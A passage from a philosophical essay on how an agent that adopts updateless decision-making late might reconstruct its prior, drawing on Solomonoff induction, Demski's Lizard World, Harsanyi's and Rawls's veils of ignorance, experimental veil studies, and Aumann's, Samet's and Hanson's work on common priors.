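Hutter's argument also takes the language as given, whereas a late adopter chooses one after it knows the outcome. Suppose the strong and weak worlds each took 11 bits to describe in the agent's old vocabulary, so s was one half. After winning, the agent decides that patience was important and gives it a short name. The description of the strong world uses this name and shrinks to 9 bits, which raises s to 0.8. The victory has influenced the agent's choice of language, even though no hypothesis mentions it. The agent could prevent this by using a language published before the contest, provided it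 didn't pick that language for the answer it gives.

The list of possibilities raises a similar problem. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) acknowledges that a Bayesian should strictly choose the hypotheses before seeing the data, which seldom happens in science. Solomonoff's prior avoids this by including every program, but a real agent can only compare the descriptions it has thought of. Suppose it starts with one way of being strong and one way of being weak, each 11 bits long. If it then thinks of three more ways of being strong, each of the same length, and none of being weak, s rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

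### The cost of locating the agent

A description of a world doesn't specify what the agent will observe, because the agent could be anywhere in it. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, therefore adds the length of a second program, which picks out the observer's experience from the world.

Without this addition, a simplicity prior would favor some absurd theories. For example, a very short program can print the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, and so on). The resulting string contains every finite string somewhere, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But predicting anything from it requires knowing where to look, and specifying the place takes about as many bits as the record itself.

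Hutter estimates that picking out one person in an ordinary universe takes about 111 bits: 75 for the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for Earth among the planets and 33 for the person among 7 billion. Hutter calls these penalties tiny compared with the differences in predictive power between theories.

The bits needed to pick out the agent within a world can matter when its choice depends on a difference of two bits. Suppose the agent is one of eight players in the 10-bit strong world and one of two in the 12-bit weak world. Picking it out takes 3 bits in the strong world and 1 bit in the weak one, so both descriptions total 13 bits, s is one half, and the agent should give. If it instead picks itself out from 7 billion people in both worlds, each description grows by 33 bits, s stays at 0.8, and the agent should keep its unit. Counting bits does not settle which group the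 agent should pick itself out from.

### Lizard World

A prior over all programs includes some very strange worlds. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on posteriors everywhere else. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for its $100. Under the prior, paying is worth half of $4,950, and refusing is worth half of the lizards' reward. If that reward exceeds $4,950, the updateless agent refuses, even though it can see that it is not in Lizard World.

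An agent that conditions on what it sees rules out Lizard World as soon as it finds itself on Earth, while an updateless agent keeps obeying the lizards. They affect its choice much as No-mega did, but no one has to propose them, because a broad prior already includes such beings.

A low weight doesn't necessarily make them harmless. If Lizard World has a prior probability of 2^−30, about one in a billion, a reward worth more than about $5.3 trillion is still enough to make refusing better. It takes few extra bits to describe a reward that large, so low weights offer protection only if there is a limit to how much any reward can matter. One might hope that other worlds reward the opposite behaviour and cancel the lizards out. They would do so exactly only if their weights and rewards balanced, and the weights depend on the language. (Some writers also worry that agents simulated inside such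 programs could manipulate the prior on purpose.)

Demski's imagined critic sees nothing wrong with the refusal. The critic argues that an updateless agent departs from what would be best on Earth alone only when its policy matters more somewhere else, which is a good reason to do so. In the critic's view, the agent must trust its prior because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give.

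Demski agrees that the refusal makes sense if one trusts the prior, but a real agent with a broad prior has no guarantee that the prior describes the situation well. Demski writes, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'." Demski also suspects that defenders of subjective priors sometimes treat them as objective without noticing, for example by moving from endorsing Solomonoff's method to believing in a multiverse of all computations. If that multiverse existed, the lizards would be real and their rewards would count, but the shortness of a program is not evidence that they are real.

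The critic's defence is even weaker for a late adopter. That defence relies on an agent having to trust its own prior, but the late adopter never held Solomonoff's prior. It would be adopting that prior now, when it already has a far more accurate description of reality that contains no lizards.

One could restrict the prior so that no possibility has unlimited influence on what the agent does in the others. The critic objects that this amounts to advising people to be deluded unless reality has the same restriction, and Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality does not. A different approach, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor, treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will ask for $100 up to five times over the same coin toss, and the agent has $500. If the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on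 tails, it pays twice, ending with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails. A third payment would raise its wealth on heads to $30,500 but lower its wealth on tails to $200, reducing the product from 6.15 million to 6.1 million.

Demski hopes that a bargain of this kind would give little to worlds that, like the lizards', require a lot from the others, but leaves the details as an open problem. The weights would then depend partly on how much each possibility required from the others, so heads and tails might get unequal weights even for a fair coin.

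## Veil-of-ignorance priors

A late adopter could choose its prior for being fair instead of accurate. It would pretend not to know which position it occupies and give each one the same chance. The economist John Harsanyi used a standpoint like this to argue that societies should maximize average utility. The political philosopher John Rawls, who called his version the veil of ignorance, used it to argue for principles that favour the worst off. (Harsanyi also brought common priors into game theory, but that is a different idea.)

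### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi described the impartial observer in 1953 and 1955. The observer compares whole societies, for example one with high taxes and one with low, without knowing whose life they would lead in either. As Gajdos and Kandil point out, this ties moral theory closely to the theory of decisions under ignorance.

The argument needs four assumptions. The observer has an equal chance of being each of the n people. When imagining life as a particular person, the observer takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so an observer who hates opera must imagine enjoying it as an opera lover would. Everyone, including the observer, ranks gambles by expected utility. Finally, the observer can compare different people's lives, such as a nurse's life under high taxes and a banker's under low ones.

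A society x is then a gamble with n equally likely prizes. If uᵢ(x) is the utility of being person i in x, the gamble is worth

V(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ(x),

which is the average utility of the people in x. The observer doesn't have to be kind. Even a wholly selfish one ranks societies this way, because it could turn out to be anybody. If a strong person can give up 1 unit so that a weak person gains 3, the average over the two of them rises by 1, which is also the value of giving in the transfer example when s is one half.

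*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the veil argument as one of three arguments in Harsanyi's 1955 paper for adding up utilities. Another, the aggregation theorem, does not use a veil. It assumes that individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. An agent that accepts this argument can take everyone's utility into account without pretending not to know who it is.

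### Which world is actual, and who one is in it

Before Omega's coin lands, the agent doesn't know which of two worlds is actual. Harsanyi's observer may know everything about the world, including each person's income and tastes, except which person the observer is.

A late adopter that wants its old prior back needs the chance that it in particular would turn out strong, which is the same kind of probability as Omega's coin has. In a contest with one winner and one loser, an agent that trained for years may have had an s of 0.9. The veil gives 1/2 however hard the agent trained, because one of the two contestants is strong and the agent is pretending not to know which one it is. The two numbers are easy to confuse because they are equal when the contestants were evenly matched.

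It also matters who would have received the 3 units. In the original example, only a weak version of the agent would have, and no such version exists. Suppose instead that the weak are other people, who do exist. The sceptic's argument against acting on an earlier prior relied on the agent's present belief that the beneficiaries exist with probability 0, but here that probability is 1. An agent that cares about others more than a third as much as about itself should therefore hand over its unit even on its present beliefs. A selfish agent still sees only a loss, so the veil argument works on it only if it agrees to ignore something it knows.

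If the strong agent gives directly to a weak person, s may not matter. Each gift takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient, so it adds 2 to the total whether the strong are common or rare, and Harsanyi's observer always approves. In the transfer example, s matters because the counterparty pays each weak agent an amount that doesn't depend on how much the strong hand over.

### The choice of reference class

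To calculate a prior probability from behind the veil of ignorance, the agent has to choose a reference class, the set of positions or individuals it treats as possibilities for itself. Suppose 1,000 individuals enter a contest, each with its own counterparty offering the usual deal. The contest leaves 100 strong and 900 weak. Ninety of the strong and 10 of the weak can reason about priors and policies in this way.

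| Reference class | s | Value of giving | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two positions, counted equally | 1/2 | +1 | Give |
| All 1,000 individuals | 1/10 | +2.6 | Give |
| The 100 able to reason this way | 9/10 | −0.6 | Keep |

All three values of s come from the same contest, and everyone agrees on the facts about it.

Counting positions is the least defensible of these, because the count depends on how finely the agent describes them, as it did under maximum entropy. Harsanyi counted individuals, which avoids this problem but requires the agent to choose a population. That might be the contestants, everyone who could have entered, or everyone who will ever live.

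The argument for counting only individuals who can reason this way is that anyone wondering which individual they are must be one of them. That may be a good rule for deciding what to believe about one's own place in the world, but it seems a poor one for ranking this policy, because an individual can receive 3 units without reasoning. The counterparty gives the units to a weak individual because of what that individual would do if strong, when it might well be able to reason. Counting only those who can reason leaves out 890 weak individuals who stand to gain.

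The answer also depends on why the agent uses the veil. If it wants to be fair, it should count everyone the policy affects. If it wants to coordinate with others who choose as it does, it has more reason to count only them, in which case it keeps its unit.

### Rawls on probabilities behind the veil

The parties who choose principles for their society behind Rawls's veil know much less than Harsanyi's observer. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, they are unaware of anyone's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls denied that this ignorance entitles them to assign equal probabilities, because they have no evidence for any particular figure and must be able to justify their choice to their descendants. Rawls thought they should choose the principle whose worst outcome is best, a rule called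 maximin.

Maximin doesn't require s, but it does require knowing how much each position starts with, which the transfer example doesn't specify. If the strong start with 10 units and the weak with none, keeping leaves the worst position at 0 and giving raises it to 3, so the agent should give even if s is 0.99. If both positions start with 10 units, giving lowers the worst outcome from 10 to 9, so the agent should keep.

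Harsanyi replied that maximin treats the worst outcome as practically certain, and that nobody who lived by it could cross a road. With starting holdings of 10 and 0, maximin does give the same choice as setting s to 0. Defenders of Rawls can answer that the parties are making one momentous choice and have no reason to use maximin for crossing roads. According to *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023), Rawls later described maximin more modestly, as a useful heuristic device.

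Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* takes a position between the two. Everyone's interests count, but those of the relatively worse off count more. In Buchak's theory of risk, a chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by some function of its probability. A cautious chooser might square the probability. With holdings of 10 and 0, and a probability s of being strong, keeping is then worth 10s² and giving is worth 3 + 6s². Giving is better while s is below about 0.87, compared with 0.75 if the probability is not squared. An agent with an s of 0.8 that became cautious in this way would switch from keeping to giving, even though its estimate of s stayed the same.

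Buchak's argument still assumes an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that this assumption is untenable. If Weithman is right, a late adopter can't derive its s from the veil of ignorance, even after settling its reference class and its attitude to risk.

### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection. Suppose two people are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine. Giving it to the first person produces the same average utility as tossing a coin for it, so a theory that ranks options only by average utility ranks them equally. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better because it gives both people a chance. Harsanyi answered that birth and circumstance have already put everyone through a lottery, and that holding another adds nothing.

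The objection raises the question of whether it matters how a late adopter became strong. Suppose one agent became strong by winning a fair coin toss, another was bound to be strong from birth, and each faces one weak person. Behind the veil, s is 1/2 for both agents, so both should give. Someone who agrees with Diamond might expect less of the first agent, since the loser of the toss had a fair chance too. Under updateless choice with an ordinary prior, more is required of the first agent. It should give because it had a real chance of being weak, whereas the second should keep because its s was always 1.

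### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi derived people's utilities from their choices between gambles. Amartya Sen objected that such utilities represent preferences and need not measure how well off anyone is, and John Weymark later developed the point. The average of these utilities might therefore not be average well-being.

The difference can reverse a choice. Suppose everyone is cautious, so that the utility representing their choices is the square root of their well-being. If a strong person's utility falls from 10 to 9, their well-being falls from 100 to 81, a loss of 19. If a weak person's utility rises from 0 to 3, their well-being rises by only 9. Their average utility rises by 1, but their average well-being falls by 5.

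Harsanyi's defenders can say that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. They can also let the observer judge this by choosing between being one person in one society and being a different person in another. But two observers may choose differently. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin examines variants of the theorem that yield sums that depend on the observer, and concludes that they fall short of utilitarianism.

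A late adopter and its counterparty could therefore agree that s is 1/2 and still disagree about what to do. If the agent's observer values a unit to the strong four times as much as a unit to the weak, giving is worth (3 − 4)/2, or −0.5. This is less of a problem when the only beneficiary is another version of the agent. The agent can then use its own attitude to risk throughout, unless being weak would have changed its tastes.

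### Hypothetical consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose I would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. Nobody can make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that I would have agreed on Monday.

This describes the late adopter's position very closely. It would have agreed to the transfer before it knew that it was strong, but nobody asked it. The usual defence of Rawls is that the imagined agreement is a way of working out what follows from ideas about fairness that we already hold, such as the idea that nobody should choose principles to suit their own talents. It was never supposed to bind anyone. If so, a strong agent's reason to make the transfer is that it accepts those ideas now. The agreement adds nothing to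 that reason, and an agent that rejects the ideas can ignore the agreement.

Defenders of updateless choice have a further reply that doesn't depend on consent. Monday's buyer offered nothing that depended on what the seller would do on Wednesday. The counterparty in the transfer example did, so giving was a good policy to have. This reply won't satisfy Dworkin, though, because the strong agent has received nothing, and a policy that would have been worth having doesn't oblige the agent to give, any more than a sale that would have been worth making obliges the owner to sell.

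### How much to know behind the veil

An agent that knew nothing behind the veil couldn't predict what any policy would do. Rawls therefore let the parties know general facts about economics, politics and human psychology, but not their own circumstances or those of their society.

It isn't obvious which of these groups a frequency belongs to. "One in ten of the contestants came out strong" is a fact about a particular contest, so Rawls's parties would not know it, but they might know the general fact that contests like this leave about one in ten strong. An agent who knows the general fact and counts individuals gets an s of 0.1, while an agent who doesn't know it has to fall back on 1/2 or refuse to name a number. "Nine in ten of those who train come out strong" also sounds general, but it gives an s of 0.9 only if the agent is allowed to remember that it trained.

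In Rawls's theory, the philosopher who sets up the thought experiment decides what the parties know. Rawls openly adjusted the setup until the resulting principles fitted our considered judgements. Having to fit many judgements about many institutions limits such adjustments somewhat. A late adopter makes only one choice and already knows which answer would lose it a unit, and people's views of what is fair tend to favour themselves. It could defend almost any s by adjusting what it is assumed to know.

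### One strategy for every agent

Meacham gives a formula for the version of cohesive decision theory that covers every possible agent. If a global strategy G assigns a comprehensive strategy to each of them, its value is

GCoEU(G) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : G) · u(wⱼ).

Here oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, and cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's present credence that it is the right one. The inner sum is the expected utility, under that candidate, of everyone following G. The agent finds the best G and does its part in it.

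This resembles Harsanyi's approach, but the ur-prior is about which world is actual, rather than giving each agent an equal chance of being anyone, and u is the utility function of the agent doing the calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and both are selfish. Alice's favourite global strategy is one in which Bob pays and she doesn't, and Bob's is the reverse. Each follows their own favourite, so neither pays, even though they agree on every probability. If both cared about their total payoff, they would choose the same global strategy and both would pay. An objective prior is therefore not enough for coordination. The agents also need shared values, or a rule that limits them to strategies that treat like agents alike.

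A problem about justice between generations has linked the veil more closely to unusual decision theories. Rawls's parties are contemporaries who don't know which generation they belong to. Since nothing they decide can make earlier generations save more, a selfish party seems to have no reason to favour saving. One proposed solution is for the parties to choose the option that would be the best news, as evidential decision theory recommends. Deciding to save would be good news because it would be evidence that earlier generations saved too, even though it can't affect what they did.

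An argument about charity also applies the veil to people who already know their position. Amy and Susie have one disease and Bob has another, and a donation can cure either Amy and Susie or Bob. Bob asks the donor to hold a lottery that gives him a 1/3 chance. Behind the veil, each person has a 2/3 chance of a cure if the donor helps the larger group. Under Bob's lottery the chance is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, so all three would have agreed not to hold it. The argument is that Bob should honour this agreement because societies do better when their members cooperate in this way. Bob has a selfish reason to honour it only if others will treat him better for doing so, and otherwise his only reason is fairness.

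### Experiments on veil reasoning

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with 6,261 participants, on whether imagining the veil changes what people choose. One group first considered a dilemma from behind the veil, saying what they would selfishly want if they were equally likely to be anyone affected, and then judged the ordinary version. A control group judged only the ordinary version. In one dilemma, pushing a person off a footbridge stops a trolley that would kill five others. Behind the veil, pushing gives a 5 in 6 chance of survival and not pushing gives 1 in 6. Participants who had done the veil exercise were more willing to approve of pushing than the control group.

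*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes an experiment in which American participants chose between an Indian charity that could cure two people of blindness for $200 and an American one that could cure one person. The researchers picked one participant at random and carried out that person's decision with real money. Participants who had done the veil exercise chose the Indian charity much more often.

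In a study with 735 participants, a self-driving car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and a control group imagined a 9 in 10 chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and other people's positions, but the veil group was more favourable to swerving, so the exact chances mattered. Bruno and colleagues report the criticism that a participant who is probably a pedestrian has a selfish reason to favour swerving. The critics gave participants even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, which weights the two positions equally rather than the ten individuals, and still found a shift towards saving more people.

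*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the late adopter's situation, because its participants knew their own ages. They considered a doctor who has one ventilator and must choose between a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either would live to 80 if saved. In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 participants, 33% of people aged 60 or over found it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 62% of those in the same age group who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient. Among people aged 18 to 30, the figures were 66% without this exercise and 62% with it.

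So people can set aside a position they know they occupy, at least when judging a case like this. But the older veil group had only 37 members, and the increase was smaller, from 33% to 55%, when the researchers included people who had failed a comprehension check. The older participants also changed only their view of what a doctor may do, which is easier than giving up a ventilator of their own.

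*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of choices that seemed to affect participants' own pay. Each of the 2,508 participants joined a group of four to harvest trees with help from an AI assistant, though the other three members were really bots. Participants chose whether the assistant should help those in the worst positions or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the best ones. Some chose before learning their own position and others afterwards. Choosing behind the veil multiplied the odds of favouring the worst off by 2.2 to 9.3 in four of the studies. There was no significant effect in the fifth, which called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B".

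After the round, the researchers gave each participant a new position and asked what they would choose if they played again. Some people had chosen to help the worst off, had benefited from it, and would now do better under the other principle. In the second study, 66% of these people kept to their choice if they had originally made it behind the veil, compared with 30% in the control group, who had always known their position. Of the veil participants who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, only 29% kept to that choice when it no longer suited them, about the same as the 33% in the control group.

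The people who kept to a choice made in ignorance are more like agents that adopted a policy early than like late adopters, because they had actually faced an uncertain draw and could remember what they chose. A late adopter is closer to the control group, most of whom switched when their interests changed. The second round was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping to their earlier choice.

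People don't always stick with a choice they made behind a veil of ignorance once they learn their own position. Bruno and colleagues asked 239 people about a self-driving car three times. At first participants saw only everyone's chances of survival. Next they learned which chances belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians, and finally they learned their own role. The option that saved the most people was supported by 64% at the first stage and 52% at the second. Once participants knew their roles, 72% of the pedestrians supported it but only 28% of the passengers, who would almost certainly have died under it. No group skipped the earlier stages, so the study can't show whether more passengers would have refused without them.

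Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that a judgement gains support if most people reach it behind the veil, provided the veil is effective and robust. The drop from 64% to 52% in Bruno and colleagues' study may not be robust, since there was no significant difference between the two veils in a follow-up with 76 people who saw the scenarios in random order. Agreement in any of these experiments would also not determine the late adopter's s, because the researchers told participants what chances to assume.

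## Common priors and where a prior comes from

Game theorists face a version of the late adopter's problem. Their models usually begin with a prior that all the players shared before any of them learned anything, but often there was no such time. The long debate over what this prior could mean has led to exact results on when present beliefs fit a single shared prior, and to a test that a late adopter can apply to its reconstructed s.

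### Harsanyi's assumption

Suppose a buyer and a seller are haggling over a house. The seller's best offer depends on what the house is worth to the buyer, which the seller doesn't know. It also depends on what the buyer thinks the seller would accept, on what the buyer thinks the seller thinks about that, and so on indefinitely. In 1967–68 John Harsanyi, the economist behind the impartial observer, showed how to model this as an ordinary game. A player's "type" is everything that player privately knows and believes. At the start, chance draws the types from a single probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then learns only their own type and conditions on it.

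The shared distribution is the common prior. Anyone who has it can calculate what each type believes about the others, which makes the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs manageable. Assuming a common prior also reflects the Harsanyi doctrine, the view that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on.

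Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, surveys the arguments and asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. One answer is that reasonable people may have different tastes but should not hold different beliefs on the same evidence. Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, adds that calling an event unlikely means something different from caring little about what happens in it, so we can't vary the two as we please. A practical answer is that a modeller who may give each player any prior can explain almost any behaviour. This gives modellers a good reason to restrict the priors they use, but it doesn't show that actual people share one.

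If the agent in the transfer example and its counterparty did share one, it would supply an s that neither could easily dispute.

### A stage that nobody lived through

Poker players share a real earlier stage, before the deal, when nobody has seen a card. Game theorists call this kind of situation asymmetric information. Under incomplete information, by contrast, the players arrive with their opinions already formed. The model still lists many possible states, but only to record what the players believe about the world and about one another. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) describes the earlier stage in such models as "at most a fiction".

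Faruk Gul made this point against a 1987 paper in which Aumann derived an equilibrium concept from Bayesian rationality. Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) rejects two readings of the model. If the states only represent beliefs about beliefs, the prior stage is meaningless, and so is the assumption that the players agreed at that stage. If the prior stage is real, the view is distinctively non-Bayesian, and the assumption that the players agreed is still problematic.

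Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hanson's summary, he argued that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, since rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. On this view, the prior expresses a principle about evidence, and nobody needs to have been through an actual prior stage. But the argument depends on the disputed claim that a body of evidence makes only one state of belief rational. Hédoin (2016) still calls the common prior assumption controversial in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*.

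*Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (Gilboa, 1992) recounts Aumann's attempt to describe the earlier stage more fully. People differ because they have learned different things, so Aumann imagined them at birth. They would still have different genes, so he went back further, to minds that could reason but didn't yet know which player they would become. His 1985 draft argued that nothing could distinguish these "empty shells", so they must have the same prior.

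Aumann then noticed a flaw and left the argument out of the published paper. Two shells could have the same list of beliefs, word for word, and still have different priors. If both lists include "I am more likely than the other shell to become player 1", shell A believes that A is more likely to become player 1, and shell B believes that B is.

Rewriting the lists without the word "I" doesn't help, because each shell would then need to know which one it is. Gilboa imagines identical shells listening to a radio broadcast about their identities. Hearing that the shell by the window is David doesn't help a shell that doesn't know it is by the window. Gilboa concludes that a rational being that doesn't know its identity at first can never learn it, which also weakens arguments from an original position like Rawls's. A late adopter can avoid this difficulty if it sets aside only the fact that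 it is strong, because it still knows who it is.

### Finding a common prior in present beliefs

We can keep the assumption without the fictional stage by stating it as a property of what the players believe now. As with a single agent's prior, each player's possible priors are the weighted averages of the posteriors that player might have. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, points out that a common prior exists when the players' sets of possible priors overlap. In a model with finitely many states, they overlap unless there is a bet on which every player expects to gain in every state.

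*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) uses an example of Gul's in which such a bet exists. Player 1 knows whether it is raining. Player 2 doesn't, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Player 1 considers these two opinions equally likely, whether or not it is raining. The table shows what a ticket pays, in cents.

| | Player 2's credence in rain is 0.4 | Player 2's credence in rain is 0.5 |
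|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

Player 1 always expects the ticket to pay 11 cents, the average payout in the row that contains the true state. Player 2 always expects it to pay 12 cents, which is 0.6 × 20 in the left column and 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 in the right. If player 2 buys the ticket from player 1 for 11.5 cents, both expect to gain half a cent, and this is common knowledge.

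So the players can't have a common prior. Player 1's beliefs require the two cells in each row to be equally likely, and player 2's credence of 0.5 requires the two cells in the right column to be equally likely. All four cells would then have a probability of 1/4, but player 2's credence of 0.4 requires the lower left cell to be 1.5 times as likely as the upper left. Aumann's theorem can't be used to show this conflict, because there is no uncertain event for which both players' probabilities are common knowledge.

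An agent and its counterparty would have trouble finding a conflict between their priors by comparing opinions. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considers finite models in which the players' priors differ but give positive probability to the same states. For any such model and any chosen depth, there is another model with a common prior in which the players' beliefs about one another match the original down to that depth. Even after ten rounds of asking what each thinks the other thinks, the two could therefore still not know whether they share a prior.

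When a common prior exists, it can be recovered from the players' present beliefs. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, imagines asking Eve what return she expects on a stock, then asking Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then asking Eve what she expects Adam's to be, and so on. The answers always converge. A common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity the players could be asked about, the limit is the same whoever answers first. That limit is then the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

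This can determine s in a version of the transfer example in which the counterparty doesn't yet know the result of the contest but has received a tip that the agent hasn't seen. The counterparty's credence that the agent is strong is 3/4 after a favourable tip and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. If the agent is strong, it assigns probability 0.8 to the tip having been favourable, and if it is weak, it assigns 0.4.

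A strong agent expects the counterparty's credence to be 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.667, and a weak one expects 0.5. The counterparty expects the agent's answer to be 0.625 after a favourable tip and 0.556 after an unfavourable one. A strong agent then expects the counterparty's answer to be 0.611, and a weak one expects 0.583. The answers are approaching 0.6, the value of s under the common prior, so the agent should give.

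The agent's beliefs about the contest are not enough to determine s. The calculation also depends on the counterparty still being unsure of the result, which connects the strong and weak possibilities. Samet proves that there is at most one common prior within each smallest group of states that can be common knowledge, but that the weights between such groups can take any values. Once it is common knowledge that the agent is strong, the strong and weak possibilities fall into separate groups, and any value of s is again consistent with the beliefs.

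Bonanno and Nehring also apply this approach to one person with an imperfect memory, treating the person's earlier and later selves as the players. One can then check, without starting from a prior, whether beliefs at different dates are consistent, though a late adopter would need to know what it believed at each date.

With infinitely many states, a common prior may not capture whether players' beliefs are consistent. Hellman and Pintér construct two cases in which the players have exactly the same set of common priors, but only one case allows a bet on which no player ever expects to lose and some player expects to gain in some state. They recommend speaking of "consistency of beliefs" instead of a common prior.

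### Hanson's pre-prior

Consistent players may still share a bad prior. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) asks what an agent can reasonably think about how it got its prior.

Ordinary models can't express the question, because every player's prior is common knowledge in them. Hanson therefore builds a larger model in which each state contains both an ordinary state of the world and an assignment of priors, p = (p₁, …, p_N), to the N agents. Agent i's pre-prior, qᵢ, is a probability distribution over these larger states. It represents what the agent would have believed, before having any prior, about the world and about which priors people would get. Hanson's pre-rationality condition is

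qᵢ(Ẽ | p) = p̃ᵢ(Ẽ | p).

E is an ordinary event, such as rain, and Ẽ is the same event in the larger model. The right-hand side is the agent's ordinary prior carried over into that model, so it equals pᵢ(E). The condition therefore requires that

qᵢ(Ẽ | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

An agent's prior should be its pre-prior conditioned on the priors that everyone received. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes this as treating the details of one's own creation like an update. The condition allows different agents to have different pre-priors.

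Hanson's main example is a gene for optimism. Suppose a child is equally likely to inherit its mother's optimism gene or its father's pessimism gene. With the optimism gene, its prior would give a new business a 0.8 chance of success, and with the pessimism gene, 0.4. By Mendel's rules, which gene the child inherits is independent of whether the business succeeds, so the pre-prior must give success the same probability in both cases. But the condition requires that probability to be 0.8 if the child inherits the optimism gene and 0.4 if it inherits the pessimism gene, so no pre-prior can meet both requirements.

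To satisfy the condition with both numbers, the child would have to believe that it had a 2/3 chance of getting the optimism gene if the business was going to succeed and a 1/4 chance if the business was going to fail. Few people who accept Mendel's rules would believe that, so a prior that depends on which gene the child happened to inherit is suspect.

The same reasoning applies to disagreements. Hanson describes two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. If both satisfy the condition, neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whatever the size of the universe. Each must think that their own prior tracks the truth, and that the other's tracks it only to the extent that it varies with their own. Agents who agree enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior. This argument for common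 priors doesn't require that everyone once agreed.

### Whether a weak agent would have reached the same figure

A late adopter can apply the same idea by asking what value of s it would have reconstructed if it had turned out weak. In the earlier case of the patient player, the agent arrived at 0.8 after winning but would have arrived at 0.3 after losing. Neither figure works as a prior in Hanson's sense, because only a strong agent arrives at 0.8 and only a weak one at 0.3. The pre-prior's chance of being strong is therefore 1 given a figure of 0.8 and 0 given a figure of 0.3.

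If the agent would reach the same figure in either position, one can't learn anything about the result from the figure. The condition then requires s to equal the chance of being strong under the pre-prior.

Taken literally, the condition also allows the agent to set s to 1 if it is strong and 0 if it is weak, because those values track the truth perfectly. But they are the posteriors, which a late adopter wants to avoid. Hanson's framework counts them as information, which it keeps separate from priors. A late adopter that isn't sure it has separated the two should apply a stricter test and check that both positions lead to the same s.

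This test catches any influence of the result on the reconstruction, even if the agent can't explain how it happened. For example, it would catch an agent that chose a description language in which its victory had a short name, if it would have chosen a different language after a defeat. The weak agent's figure serves only to show whether the result has shifted the strong agent's figure. It affects no payment, because a weak agent has nothing to hand over.

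A failed test doesn't show what s should have been. Suppose the agent would reconstruct s as 0.9 if strong and 0.5 if weak. If it takes the plain average, s is 0.7 and it should give its unit. It could instead weight each figure by the chance of being in the position that leads to it. Then s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s), so s is about 0.83 and it should keep its unit. Hanson's condition gives no reason to prefer either method.

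Passing the test doesn't make a figure right, either. Suppose half of the people with the agent's training are strong, but everyone in the field believes nine in ten are. The agent would reconstruct 0.9 whether it was strong or weak, so it passes the test and keeps its unit. Yet with the correct s of 0.5, giving is worth a full unit on average. Hanson makes a similar point about genes, noting that a prior that depends on the average attitudes of a whole species may not violate the condition. An agent that always sets s to 0.99 without looking at any evidence also passes.

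### Objections to looking behind a prior

Whatever gave an agent its prior probably also shaped its pre-prior. An optimist, for example, may be optimistic about the reliability of the process that assigns priors. If a prior has to be checked against a pre-prior, the pre-prior seems to need checking against another, and so on.

Hanson's paper offers a partial answer to a related worry, that our beliefs about the origins of priors come from things we learned during our lives. The condition still works if both sides take some background information B as given:

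qᵢ(Ẽ | p₁, …, p_N, B̃) = pᵢ(E | B).

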